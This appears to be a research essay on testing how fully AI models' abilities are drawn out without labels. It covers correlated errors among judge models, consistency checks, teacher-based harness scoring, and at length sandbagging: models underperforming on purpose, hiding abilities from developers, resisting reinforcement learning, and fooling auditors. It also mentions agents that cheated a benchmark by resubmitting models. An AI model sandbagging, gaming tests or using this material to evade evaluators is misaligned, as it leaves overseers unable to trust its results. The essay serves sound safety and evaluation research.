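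The formula can't detect the problem because the agreement rates would be the same if all three judges had been right about that tenth of the questions. In fact, the same three rates are compatible with a wide range of accuracies:

| Share of questions on which all three judges give the same wrong answer | True accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 20% | 73% |

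Without labels, the laboratory can't tell which row applies. Adding judges won't help if they share the same blind spot. If they are also equally accurate, every trio will give the same wrong estimate, so the estimate will look reliable.

The assumption also fails when judges all find the same questions hard, even without a common misconception. If three judges are each 95% accurate on the easy half of the questions and 65% on the hard half, each judge's true accuracy is 80%, but the formula gives 84%.

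### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

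Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They had to correct for accuracy, since two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions anyway. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. On questions with four options, two 90% models should agree about 81.3% of the time. If they agree 90% of the time, κ is 0.087/0.187, or about 0.46.

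Shared mistakes also distort comparisons between models. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B graded answers without an answer key. It rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored higher, with 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

Another way to describe the problem is to count how many independent votes a panel is worth. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is roughly

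k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judges' average correlation was 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Even with access to the correct answers, established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

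Those correct answers were the majority judgments of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may have been defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

The best models of 2026 are more accurate judges, but their errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. On one dataset they were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. For judges with 92% accuracy and this correlation, the three-judge formula would give an accuracy of about 97%, which understates their error rate by more than half.

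Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. Mixing strong and weak judges helped more, because the correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was only 0.07. But the three-judge formula requires every pair of judges to make independent errors, and any trio from these two groups includes at least two judges from the same group. More independence also doesn't guarantee a better verdict. A mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

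*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the correct answer. However, a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%).

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to voting, and reports that agreement between different models can select better answers than a model trained to grade reasoning steps. But it finds that voting improves accuracy only to the extent that the models' errors differ. Repeated answers from one model can give a clearer signal of confidence than a panel's answers and still be less accurate, because the model repeats its own mistakes. If the laboratory asks a model the same strategy question 20 times and gets the same answer 19 times, this mainly shows that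 the answer is stable.

With a small set of labelled questions, a tester can measure shared errors directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a measure that allows for randomness in the answers. To compare two models, the tester has each model answer every question five times and pairs every run of one with every run of the other. Among the pairs in which at least one run is wrong, she counts how often both give the same wrong answer. For research strategy, though, she would have to measure shared errors on a proxy task and assume that the models share mistakes to a similar extent on the real one.

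### Contradictions within one model's answers

A laboratory with only one model can check whether the model's answers contradict each other. Suppose the model behind the funding memo gives research line A a 70% chance of producing a usable method, and gives a 50% chance that another laboratory will adopt the method if it exists. These figures imply a 35% chance of both. If the model separately puts that chance at 20%, at least one of the three figures is wrong. If it answers 35%, the figures are consistent, but 20%, 50% and 10% would be consistent too, and the two sets can't both be right.

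*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looked for contradictions in three areas where individual answers are hard to check: chess, forecasting and law. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69% when the researchers rotated or mirrored the board in ways that make no difference to the game. In 78 of 1,560 legal cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused a defendant bail but granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse.

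The chess result shows why a tester can't treat contradictions as a direct measure of ability. Changing the board's orientation moved Leela's evaluation by more than a quarter of the full scale, a serious contradiction, in only 0.09% of positions. A contradiction proves that the model made an error somewhere, but the model may still be better than any person at the task. A lack of contradictions may also mean that the tester didn't look hard enough. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large contradictions with a targeted search as with random sampling.

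Better prompting can reduce one kind of contradiction without making the model more consistent in general. Telling GPT-4 to answer each forecasting question together with its opposite cut the share of question pairs with serious contradictions from 10.9% to 2.9%. But its answers to rephrased questions became slightly less consistent, and its conditional probabilities didn't improve.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They measured each contradiction by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities, and compared these profits with Brier scores on questions with known outcomes. A positive correlation in the table means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

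| Consistency check | Correlation on prediction-market questions | Correlation on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities fit together, as in the memo example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A rephrased question gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check looks promising for long-range forecasts, since a tester can apply it immediately. But the experiment covered a small number of forecasters built on models from 2024. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation may be much weaker when a tester compares two prompts for the same model.

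A model's answers can also be consistent but uninformative. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rephrased questions. It fails the conditional check, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. This may be one reason the conditional check tracked accuracy better.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues also adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the adjustments targeted, but not reliably more accurate. So the laboratory can't assume that a harness has drawn out more of the model's ability just because it makes the memo's forecasts more consistent. For the same reason, a model trained for consistency, as with the ICM algorithm, needs a separate test of accuracy.

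Researchers can also estimate accuracy by combining agreement between models with contradictions among their answers. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) did this for classifiers whose answers have to obey logical rules, such as that an item can't belong to two mutually exclusive categories. On four datasets, the estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies. Research strategy has far fewer such rules.

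### Using a larger model's answers to rank harnesses

A tester can also use a better model's answers in place of labels. Luthra, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis*, did this for harnesses that store corrections and use them in later answers. Their motivation came from an AI agent that sorts emails for Sublime Security. Customers usually report only the agent's serious mistakes, so the company lacks a fair set of labels for comparing harnesses.

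Their procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a small and a large model from the same family to label many examples. If they often disagree, assume that the larger one is usually right and make it the teacher. The smaller one is the student.
2. Divide the examples into five parts. Let the student answer the first part in the harness, then give it up to five corrections based on the teacher's answers.
3. Repeat this with the next three parts, so the student receives at most 20 corrections.
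4. On the fifth part, score the student against the teacher's answers, once with the harness and once without. The difference, ΔT, is the estimated gain.

The researchers tried this on three security tasks with true labels, so they could also measure the real gain, ΔG. The tasks were sorting emails into phishing, spam and harmless; identifying the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability; and identifying an attacker's tactic. The model pairs were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1, and Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters.

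The researchers compared three harnesses. One reminded the student of similar past errors, another showed it the corrected examples without mentioning the errors, and the third had it write a short lesson from each mistake. As a control, they repeated the runs with deliberately wrong corrections.

Luthra and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between ΔT and ΔG. The two had the same sign in most cases, so in those cases a tester could have told from the teacher's answers alone whether a harness helped. The correlation was about as strong when teacher and student came from different model families, as long as the teacher was better at the task, so a shared family doesn't seem to explain the result.

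The earlier formula for label errors helps to explain why this works, with the teacher's answers as the faulty labels. On yes-or-no questions, if the teacher's accuracy is p_T and its errors are independent of the student's,

ΔT = (2p_T − 1) ΔG.

If the teacher is 90% accurate and a harness raises the student's accuracy from 60% to 70%, the student's agreement with the teacher rises from 58% to 66%. The 10-point gain in accuracy appears as an 8-point gain in agreement. Every harness's gain shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of the harnesses doesn't change.

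The correlation was noticeably weaker when student and teacher were close in ability or when both were very bad at the task, as with Qwen on the vulnerability task. The formula explains why very weak teachers weaken the correlation. If the teacher is only 55% accurate, a real gain of 10 points appears as 1 point, which noise can easily hide.

When the two models are close in ability, many of the teacher's corrections are wrong. If the models' errors are independent, a teacher with 90% accuracy is right in 86% of its disagreements with a 60% student, but a teacher with 70% accuracy is right in only 56% of its disagreements with a 65% student.

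A student that learns the teacher's errors can raise its agreement score while becoming less accurate. Suppose the student with 60% accuracy starts to copy every mistake made by the teacher with 90% accuracy, and its other answers stay the same. Its agreement with the teacher rises from 58% to 64%, but its accuracy falls to 54%.

A tester without labels will find it hard to confirm that the teacher is much better than the student, because frequent disagreement between them isn't enough evidence. If errors are independent, a 60% accurate student and a 90% accurate teacher disagree on 42% of yes-or-no questions, but two models that are both 60% accurate disagree on 48%. The first step of the procedure therefore depends on the assumption that the larger model is better. Luthra and colleagues suggest checking a handful of labelled examples to rule out a very weak teacher, which is easy for emails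 but not for funding memos.

Some of the gains may also come from teaching. In Goel and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments, strong students correctly answered some questions that their weak teachers got right but that copies of the students trained on true labels got wrong. The strong students must have learned something from their teachers beyond what ordinary elicitation drew out. A teacher stronger than its student can probably teach it even more, so ΔT does not measure elicitation alone.

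### The strongest model has no teacher

The procedure fails for the strongest available model, which is often the one a laboratory most wants to measure. The formula requires only that the teacher beats chance and makes independent errors, so a weaker teacher could work in theory. But a weaker or equally good model probably shares many of the strongest model's mistakes, and those shared mistakes may be the ones a better harness fixes.

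Suppose the strongest model with a plain prompt and a reference model are both 80% accurate and make all the same mistakes, so they agree on every question. A harness then fixes half of the strongest model's mistakes. The model's accuracy rises to 90%, but its agreement with the reference falls to 90%. A tester who relied on the reference would conclude that the harness had made the model less accurate. Kim and colleagues found a related bias in practice. When they used one model's answers as the answer key, more accurate models scored lower than they should have, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

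Models of the same strength did not reliably pick the more accurate answer. On the email task, Luthra and colleagues showed a copy of the student two labels, one produced with the harness and one without, and asked which was more accurate. GPT-4.1 nano changed its verdict in 96% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the labels. Across all three model families, the judges were right 48% of the time when at least one label was correct. Choosing between the student's label and the teacher's, they preferred the student's in 78% of the verdicts that stayed the same after the swap, and were right only 25% of the time overall. These judges were small models that saw only labels, so stronger judges that can examine the reasoning may do better.

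A laboratory could instead test the harness on weaker models, with the strongest model as their teacher, and assume that the results carry over. Luthra and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that a harness that helps several model families in this way will also help a frontier model that receives corrections from people. Starace and McFadyen and colleagues found that the benefit of better elicitation can also vary with a model's ability. The best harness for a small model may therefore not be the best one for the strongest.

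Even with a good reference model, it is easier to rank elicitation methods than to measure how far they are from the ceiling. Suppose three methods bring a model's agreement with an independent reference to 66%, 70% and 74% on yes-or-no questions. If the reference is 90% accurate, the model's accuracies are 70%, 75% and 80%. If the reference is 80% accurate, they are about 77%, 83% and 90%. In both cases the order is the same, and the second method closes half of the gap between the first and the third. But this PGR of 50% treats the third method as the ceiling, which it may not be. The reference's accuracy isn't a ceiling either, because a well-elicited model might outperform it.

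## When a model may be holding back on purpose

All the measures so far assume that a better set-up gets better work out of a model. This assumption fails when a model sandbags, or underperforms on purpose. An ordinary weakness, such as failing to check its own work, tends to hurt a model on many kinds of task, so a fix that helps with coding will probably help with planning too. But a sandbagging model can choose which tasks to do badly. It might repair software as well as it can, because failed tests would expose it, and put little effort into the funding memo, which nobody can check.

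If a model is holding back on purpose, the laboratory can learn very little about the target task from a good result on a proxy task. Suppose the model succeeds on 80% of checkable tasks and could do equally well on strategy memos, but only 40% of the memos it delivers are good. More tests on checkable tasks would never reveal this gap. If experts could judge a random sample of the memos, they would find that about 40% are good, but not that the model could have reached 80%. Critics may also find no fault in a memo that contains no errors but leaves out the model's best idea.

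A risk assessor faces the opposite error, in which the model does badly on the test but well in real use. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) consider that a model might hide a dangerous ability so that developers don't add extra safeguards, or hide a talent for safety research because developers could use that research to restrict it.

A model can also underperform selectively without planning to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mentions developers who try to remove a dangerous skill but only suppress it.

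Evidence of deliberate sandbagging in current models is limited. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) includes 32 transcripts in which models gave up on a task unprompted, with ample resources left, but giving up doesn't prove that they underperformed on purpose. Jang and colleagues found that leading models can reason explicitly about avoiding good answers during training if they know enough about how that training works. The models' ability to reason this way exceeded their tendency to act on it.

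### What each kind of test assumes

Evan Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, sorts tests by what has to be true for their results to be reliable.

| Test | What would make it fail | Hubinger's view |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model as it is | The model recognises the test and games it | Not reliable for advanced models |
| Train it on the task with reinforcement learning, then test it | Exploration hacking: the model never tries the actions that training would reward | Better, but it can fail |
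| Train it on ready-made examples of the same kind as the test questions, then test it | Gradient hacking: the model controls how training changes it | Probably reliable until models are well beyond human ability |
| Examine how the model works internally | Unknown | Promising, but nobody can yet tell how well they understand a model |

The first kind is weak because the model loses nothing by answering wrongly. Making the test more realistic may not help, because a cautious model can assume it is being tested until it sees evidence no tester could fake. Hubinger cites Paul Christiano's example of a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody can currently factor it.

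Training changes this, because it penalises bad answers. But in reinforcement learning the model produces its own training data. A common method has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces an attempt in proportion to

Rᵢ − R̄,

where Rᵢ is the attempt's reward and R̄ is the average for the group. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. An honest model may simply never happen on a good strategy, but a model that holds back can avoid one on purpose. From the outside, the run looks the same as one with a model that can't do the task.

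Ready-made examples avoid this problem because the model does not control what they contain. To defeat this kind of training, the model would have to predict how training will change its parameters and adjust its thinking accordingly. Hubinger expects this to be very hard unless developers let the model edit its parameters or keep a record of its commitments.

### Test models with a known ceiling

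Nobody can check these claims on an ordinary model, because nobody knows which of its abilities are hidden. Researchers therefore build models in which they have hidden a known ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to solve problems well when the prompt contains a password and to perform like a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password is the ceiling and the locked score is the baseline, so researchers can calculate the PGR of any method that tries to recover the ability without the password.

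Their models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On tasks with long answers, such as code and maths, training on a single good worked answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one carries less information. More examples could not fully make up for poor quality. Models trained on answers from the weaker Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B but stayed below the ceiling.

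Reinforcement learning was less dependable. Rewarding correct answers recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining faults in code, as long as the locked model was not too bad to begin with. In maths, the locked model was imitating a very weak model and rarely produced a correct answer, so there was little to reward.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues tested password-locked models and a second type designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both types, while steering (changing a model's internal activations as it answers) did not. On programming problems, only training recovered the hidden ability in the harder type. A tester who had tried only multiple-choice questions would have greatly overestimated how well prompting works. The same mistake could happen with a funding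 memo, which is closer to a program than to a multiple-choice question.

Jang and colleagues built models that could resist reinforcement learning. On coding tasks, their model normally passed about 65% of the tests, but only about 20% when there were signs of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning barely changed the lower score if the researchers had trained this behavior in thoroughly, though it did raise the score of a less thoroughly trained version. Supervised training on good solutions brought the model back to its normal level in about 100 steps. As Hubinger predicted, training on ready-made examples worked where reinforcement learning failed.

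### Looking for the models that hold back

In those experiments, the researchers knew which models were underperforming on purpose. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, withheld that information from the investigators. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had unusual behaviors, such as switching languages while reasoning, to confuse the investigators. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

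In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and declared only Cedar fit for deployment, although Cedar was sandbagging on most of the tasks.

Most of its methods failed for lack of a reliable baseline:

- **Reading transcripts.** Cedar imitated a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Another model, Yew, was an unaltered small model padded with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected more of a model that size and rated it 95% likely to be sandbagging.
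- **Changing the prompt.** The team looked for suspicious jumps in performance, but honest models often improved as much as Cedar, sometimes with prompts that had nothing to do with the task.
- **Probing activations.** Probes trained to recognise deception gave consistently high readings for Cedar. But they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

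Asking the models directly doesn't seem to help either. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked both ordinary and deliberately altered models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which the red team had used to make both its sandbagging models, gave false confessions on three of the questions, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave them on six.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model and measured the improvement. This revealed that Cedar was sandbagging. The team still got only two of the five right, partly because it ran out of time. It never trained Oak, the other sandbagging model, on the computer-security challenges, which were the only tasks where Oak held back. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement on the security challenges, and lowered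 its estimate of the probability that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%.

When the researchers later trained Oak on a correct solution to one of those challenges, its score rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 from its password. The PGR is therefore about 270%, so besides recovering the hidden ability, the training must have taught Oak something or drawn out ability that the password did not unlock.

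Honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions after training on a single example. Several reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way, so they only had to copy the winning moves from the example. A tester who saw such a jump in a model with no known password could easily mistake teaching for the recovery of a hidden skill.

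Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Removing it is enough for a tester who only wants the model's best work, but a developer deciding whether to trust the model also needs to know why it was doing badly. A 10-point gain could mean that the earlier prompt was weak or that the model had been deceiving its testers.

### When the reward is wrong

Joe Carlsmith makes the hopeful case in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can get a model to do a task if the model is capable of it and not wildly superhuman, and if people can check whether the model has done it. His example of a checkable task, borrowed from Carl Shulman, is hacking a computer that will show a blue banana on its screen only if someone has hacked it. The hypothesis doesn't cover the funding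 memo, because there is no comparable way to check the memo.

When answers can't be checked, training may fail to bring out the hidden ability or may make it harder to elicit. For example, a model might put full effort into only one memo in ten while the laboratory trains it on a grader's scores, using each score's difference from the average, as before.

| Grader's score for full-effort memos | Grader's score for held-back memos | Average | Training signal for full-effort memos |
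|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 7.1 | +0.9 |
| 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 6.9 | −0.9 |

In the first row, training brings out the better memos. In the second, it doesn't favor them. In the third, the grader gives the better memos lower scores, perhaps because they contain an unfamiliar argument, and training makes them rarer. The average score then rises slowly from 6.9 towards 7 and levels off. To a tester, the model would look as if it had reached its ceiling, and the argument that training bounds what an honest model can do would seem to confirm this. The model doesn't have to resist training, since a mediocre memo already earns full marks. An adversarial search for bad memos with high scores wouldn't reveal the problem in the third row unless the tester also looked for good memos with low scores.

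The laboratory could train on examples instead of rewards, but the successful experiments with examples also relied on labels. The blue team chose a solution it knew to be correct and kept the version of the trained model that scored highest on the test. Jang and colleagues got their coding examples from a smaller model rather than from experts, but they kept only solutions that performed well. Nobody can filter strategy memos this way, so the laboratory would be left with examples of unknown quality, and Greenblatt and colleagues found that poor examples recover only part of the ability.

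Hubinger suggests starting with weak human examples and then using reinforcement learning to push the model further. To hold back on purpose, a model would have to distinguish the tasks people can demonstrate from those they can't, because it can safely fail only on the second kind. Whether people can demonstrate a task would often be hard to judge, though it might be obvious for research strategy.

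The remaining option is to train on checkable tasks and hope that the effort carries over to the others. Greenblatt and colleagues found that it often did, even between subjects locked with different passwords. In the auditing game, the result depended on the model. Cedar, which held back almost everywhere, gained 17 points on the security challenges after training on one science question. Oak held back on one kind of task and showed almost no such transfer. A model that sandbags only where nobody can check would resemble Oak, and the laboratory would have no score to show that the training had failed.

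In *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, Redwood Research is uncertain how hard sandbagging is to prevent. It expects training to stop sandbagging easily in some domains and sees little hope in others, but thinks careful countermeasures would substantially lower the risk.

### How far to trust artificial test models

The test models are probably too easy to unlock. Their creators added the habit of underperforming late and through narrow training, so a little more training may remove it. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. They had also trained the hidden skill specifically, which may have made it easier to elicit than a naturally hidden one would be. None of these models had a goal of its own to protect. A model that did might perform well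 whenever it suspected it was being trained and continue to hold back elsewhere.

*An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* describes countermeasures that seemed to stop models from sandbagging when instructed to, but had only damaged the models' ability to follow instructions of any kind. They would not have stopped a model that sandbagged without being instructed to. The researchers wanted to repeat the test on models trained to sandbag, but had trouble making any that kept sandbagging after even weak countermeasures.

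In other ways, the test models may be harder to catch than real ones. The red team trained Cedar directly to underperform, so it never had to work out when or how. A real model might have to reason about this in writing, where a monitor could catch it. In a practice round, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts. That model had learned from instructions to underperform and sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. Jang and colleagues' models also reasoned openly about underperforming, and an automated monitor could distinguish them from honestly weak models even when it saw only their final answers. Cedar may also have had no real concept of itself as sandbagging, and probes and direct questions might work better on a model that did.

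The auditing game doesn't yield a detection rate for real models. Its final round had two sandbagging models, both made from the same original model, and every task in the game had a clear answer. Taylor and colleagues did not test open-ended work such as steering research, where they expect sandbagging to be harder to detect.

Sandbagging is measured against an ability that may be unknown. *Propensities Please* (2026) avoids the need for that ceiling by examining whether a model is prepared to underperform at all when it believes that oversight is effective, rather than whether it underperformed on a given test. In its scenario, the instructions tell the model that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead developers to modify it, and that it should therefore do badly in secret. These instructions supply the motive artificially, as a password does. A laboratory that found such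 a tendency would have reason to distrust its proxy results, but it still wouldn't know how much better the funding memo could have been.

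## Following progress over time with imperfect measures

A laboratory with good reason to think its model isn't holding back on purpose may be able to tell whether its elicitation is improving, even though it can't measure how far the model's funding memos fall short of the best the model could write.

A rising score is not enough to show that elicitation has improved, because laboratories replace their models as well as their methods. Suppose last year's model succeeded on 40% of research plans in last year's harness, and this year's model succeeds on 60% in a new one. (Figures in this section are made up unless a source is named.) If the new model reaches 55% in the old harness, the new harness accounts for only 5 of the 20 points.

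The elicitation gap may even have grown. If the best possible elicitation would have brought the old model to 50% and the new one to 80%, the gap has doubled from 10 points to 20. The laboratory can measure how much the harness contributes by running the old harness on every new model, but it can't observe the growth in the gap.

### Ranking methods and judging a level

The laboratory only needs to know which of two harnesses is better to choose between them, so an easily measured proxy may be enough. But it needs to know how good a model's work is before deciding whether the model can be trusted to direct research. If a model scores 60%, 70% and 80% with three harnesses on an exam about research methods, it probably also writes the best memos with the third. But the shares of good memos could be 20%, 45% and 50%, or 5%, 6% and 7%.

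In his 2026 proposals for testing models on work that is hard to check, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests using proxies to find out whether a change helps, and a more expensive test to find out whether a model has reached a particular level. His example is the exam benchmark MMLU. A higher score tends to go with a better chatbot, but it is hard to say how good a chatbot a given score implies. A proxy can also reduce the number of expensive tests. If a laboratory has 16 versions of a model in order of proxy score and knows that the last one is good enough, it can find the first good one with four expensive tests by halving the range each time, provided true quality rises in the same order.

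Older evidence suggests that rankings can hold up under heavy reuse of a test. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites studies of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and of the competition site Kaggle. Methods from thousands of papers and teams had been tuned to the same public data, yet they ranked in much the same order on new data. However, those methods classified images or predicted known outcomes, so their scores could not be raised by persuading a grader.

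Greenblatt suggests laboratories could save computation by comparing methods on weaker models. But rankings of methods, like rankings of harnesses, may not carry over to stronger models. Wen and colleagues found that approaches using reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, but they think these approaches might work on more capable ones.

A strict pass mark can hide progress. Suppose a research plan succeeds only if it meets ten requirements, and the model meets each one independently with probability q. The success rate is q¹⁰, or 3% when q is 70%, 11% when q is 80% and 35% when q is 90%. A tester who counts only complete successes would see little of the early improvement, so she should also record how many requirements each plan meets. This count helps track progress, although a plan that meets nine of the ten requirements still fails.

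### Cheap tests with occasional expensive checks

Greenblatt proposes that laboratories use tests that are easy to run while developing methods, and periodically check those methods with more accurate tests that take more work. For instance, a laboratory might have an AI grader compare a model's answers with human answers every day, and ask experts to examine a project in depth every few months. The daily test is flawed because the best answer may differ from the human one. It is most useful when it measures a specific problem that a more accurate test has already revealed.

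He also recommends keeping a second set of tests that is only weakly related to the first. A method that improves scores on the set used to develop it but not on the other has probably overfitted. A laboratory with several kinds of task can train on some and test on the rest, then change which ones it leaves out. He prefers methods that researchers have some reason to expect to work, because a method chosen only for its high score is more likely to be exploiting the test.

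Greenblatt reports no experiments that test these proposals. He assumes that developers deal separately with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, and with other problems that would make behavioural tests very misleading. Even then, he expects the tests to provide useful feedback for improving methods but not high assurance. He thinks the testing would probably be "a huge mess" if developers had only a few months.

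*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* gives an example of testing at several levels, although its agents were reducing known faults such as deception rather than eliciting abilities. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers then chose among the leading methods using another benchmark, hidden from the agents. Finally, they tested the chosen method with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Petri played no part in choosing the method, so that choice could not inflate its result.

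The agents' main score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap they closed:

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_k)^(1/k),

where cᵢ is the share closed on benchmark i. If a method closes 60%, 60% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 42%, but the geometric mean is only 26%. This makes it harder to win by exploiting one test. When the researchers had agents improve their score on a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

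For several benchmarks, Petri results improved as benchmark scores rose, which supports using these less expensive tests to guide development. But the benchmarks could not settle every comparison. Agents required to propose more novel methods did as well as ordinary agents or better on the benchmarks, but under Petri the novel method was much better at reducing power-seeking and worse at reducing sycophancy.

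Repeated testing also inflates the winning score. The best method for each fault came from about 150 candidates. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. Some agents deliberately exploited this noise. Of the 39 methods the researchers flagged for cheating, 26 involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Testing the winner again on new tasks removes this bias.

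An expensive test loses its independence once developers start optimising for it. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to raise the Petri score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result was 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Like any score chosen for being the highest, the 65% may be too high, and checking it would require a different audit.

New tasks can expose an overfitted method. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested programs that automatically improve an agent's harness, giving them one set of tasks and then a second. One of these programs, GEPA, made strong gains on the first set, and a single score at that point would have made it look successful. But those gains transferred weakly or even negatively to the second set.

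In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), language models searched for faster versions of programs, and 37 of 53 improvements (70%) also worked under changed conditions. One physics simulation that failed had counted as an improvement because it was faster on small grids. It was already slower than the original on the larger grids in the same test, so breaking down the results by size would have revealed the problem before any new test. Some other programs had improved but could not run faster under the new conditions because the hardware had reached its limit, so not every failure was due to overfitting.

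### A constructed example of overfitting

Suppose a laboratory tries five ways of eliciting research plans from one model:

- **A** is a plain prompt.
- **B** is a better prompt.
- **C** adds a harness with tools.
- **D** also generates many drafts and keeps the one that an AI grader scores highest.
- **E** trains the model on that grader's scores.

In the first cheap test, the same grader passes or fails 2,000 plans from each method. In the second, the model predicts the results of finished experiments, and a program scores the predictions. In the expensive test, experts carry out 400 plans from each method.

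| Method | Cheap test | Second cheap test | Success rate implied by the cheap test | Success rate in the expensive test | Share of bad plans the grader passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 55% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| C | 56% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| D | 62% | 60% | 70% | 61% | 34% |
| E | 68% | 58% | 80% | 59% | 51% |

For the first three methods, the grader fails 20% of good plans and passes 20% of bad ones. If the true success rate is p, the earlier formula for label errors gives a pass rate of 0.2 + 0.6p. The laboratory solves this for p to get the implied success rates in the table. If the grader's error rates stayed the same for E, E would succeed 80% of the time, but the experts find that it succeeds only 59% of the time.

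With 400 plans, each expert figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance can't explain a shortfall of 21 points. The shortfall arises because D and E favour plans that appeal to the grader, including bad ones. As the last column shows, the grader now passes about half of E's bad plans. Greenblatt suggests measuring overfitting this way, by choosing methods with a cheap form of oversight, evaluating them with a better one, and checking whether the results fall by more than ordinary grading errors would predict.

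Scores on the second cheap test stop improving at D. The laboratory could treat this early warning as a reason to pay for expert tests, but not as proof that D is overfitted, since a method can improve research plans without improving predictions.

The two main tests also give different estimates of how much of the gap C has closed. If the ceiling is E's score of 68% on the cheap test, C's PGR is (56 − 44)/(68 − 44), or 50%. On the expensive test, the ceiling is D's 61%, and C's PGR is 20/21, or 95%. The laboratory now has good evidence that D and E added little. It could use prediction-powered inference to make the expert estimates more precise.

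### Varying the quality of oversight

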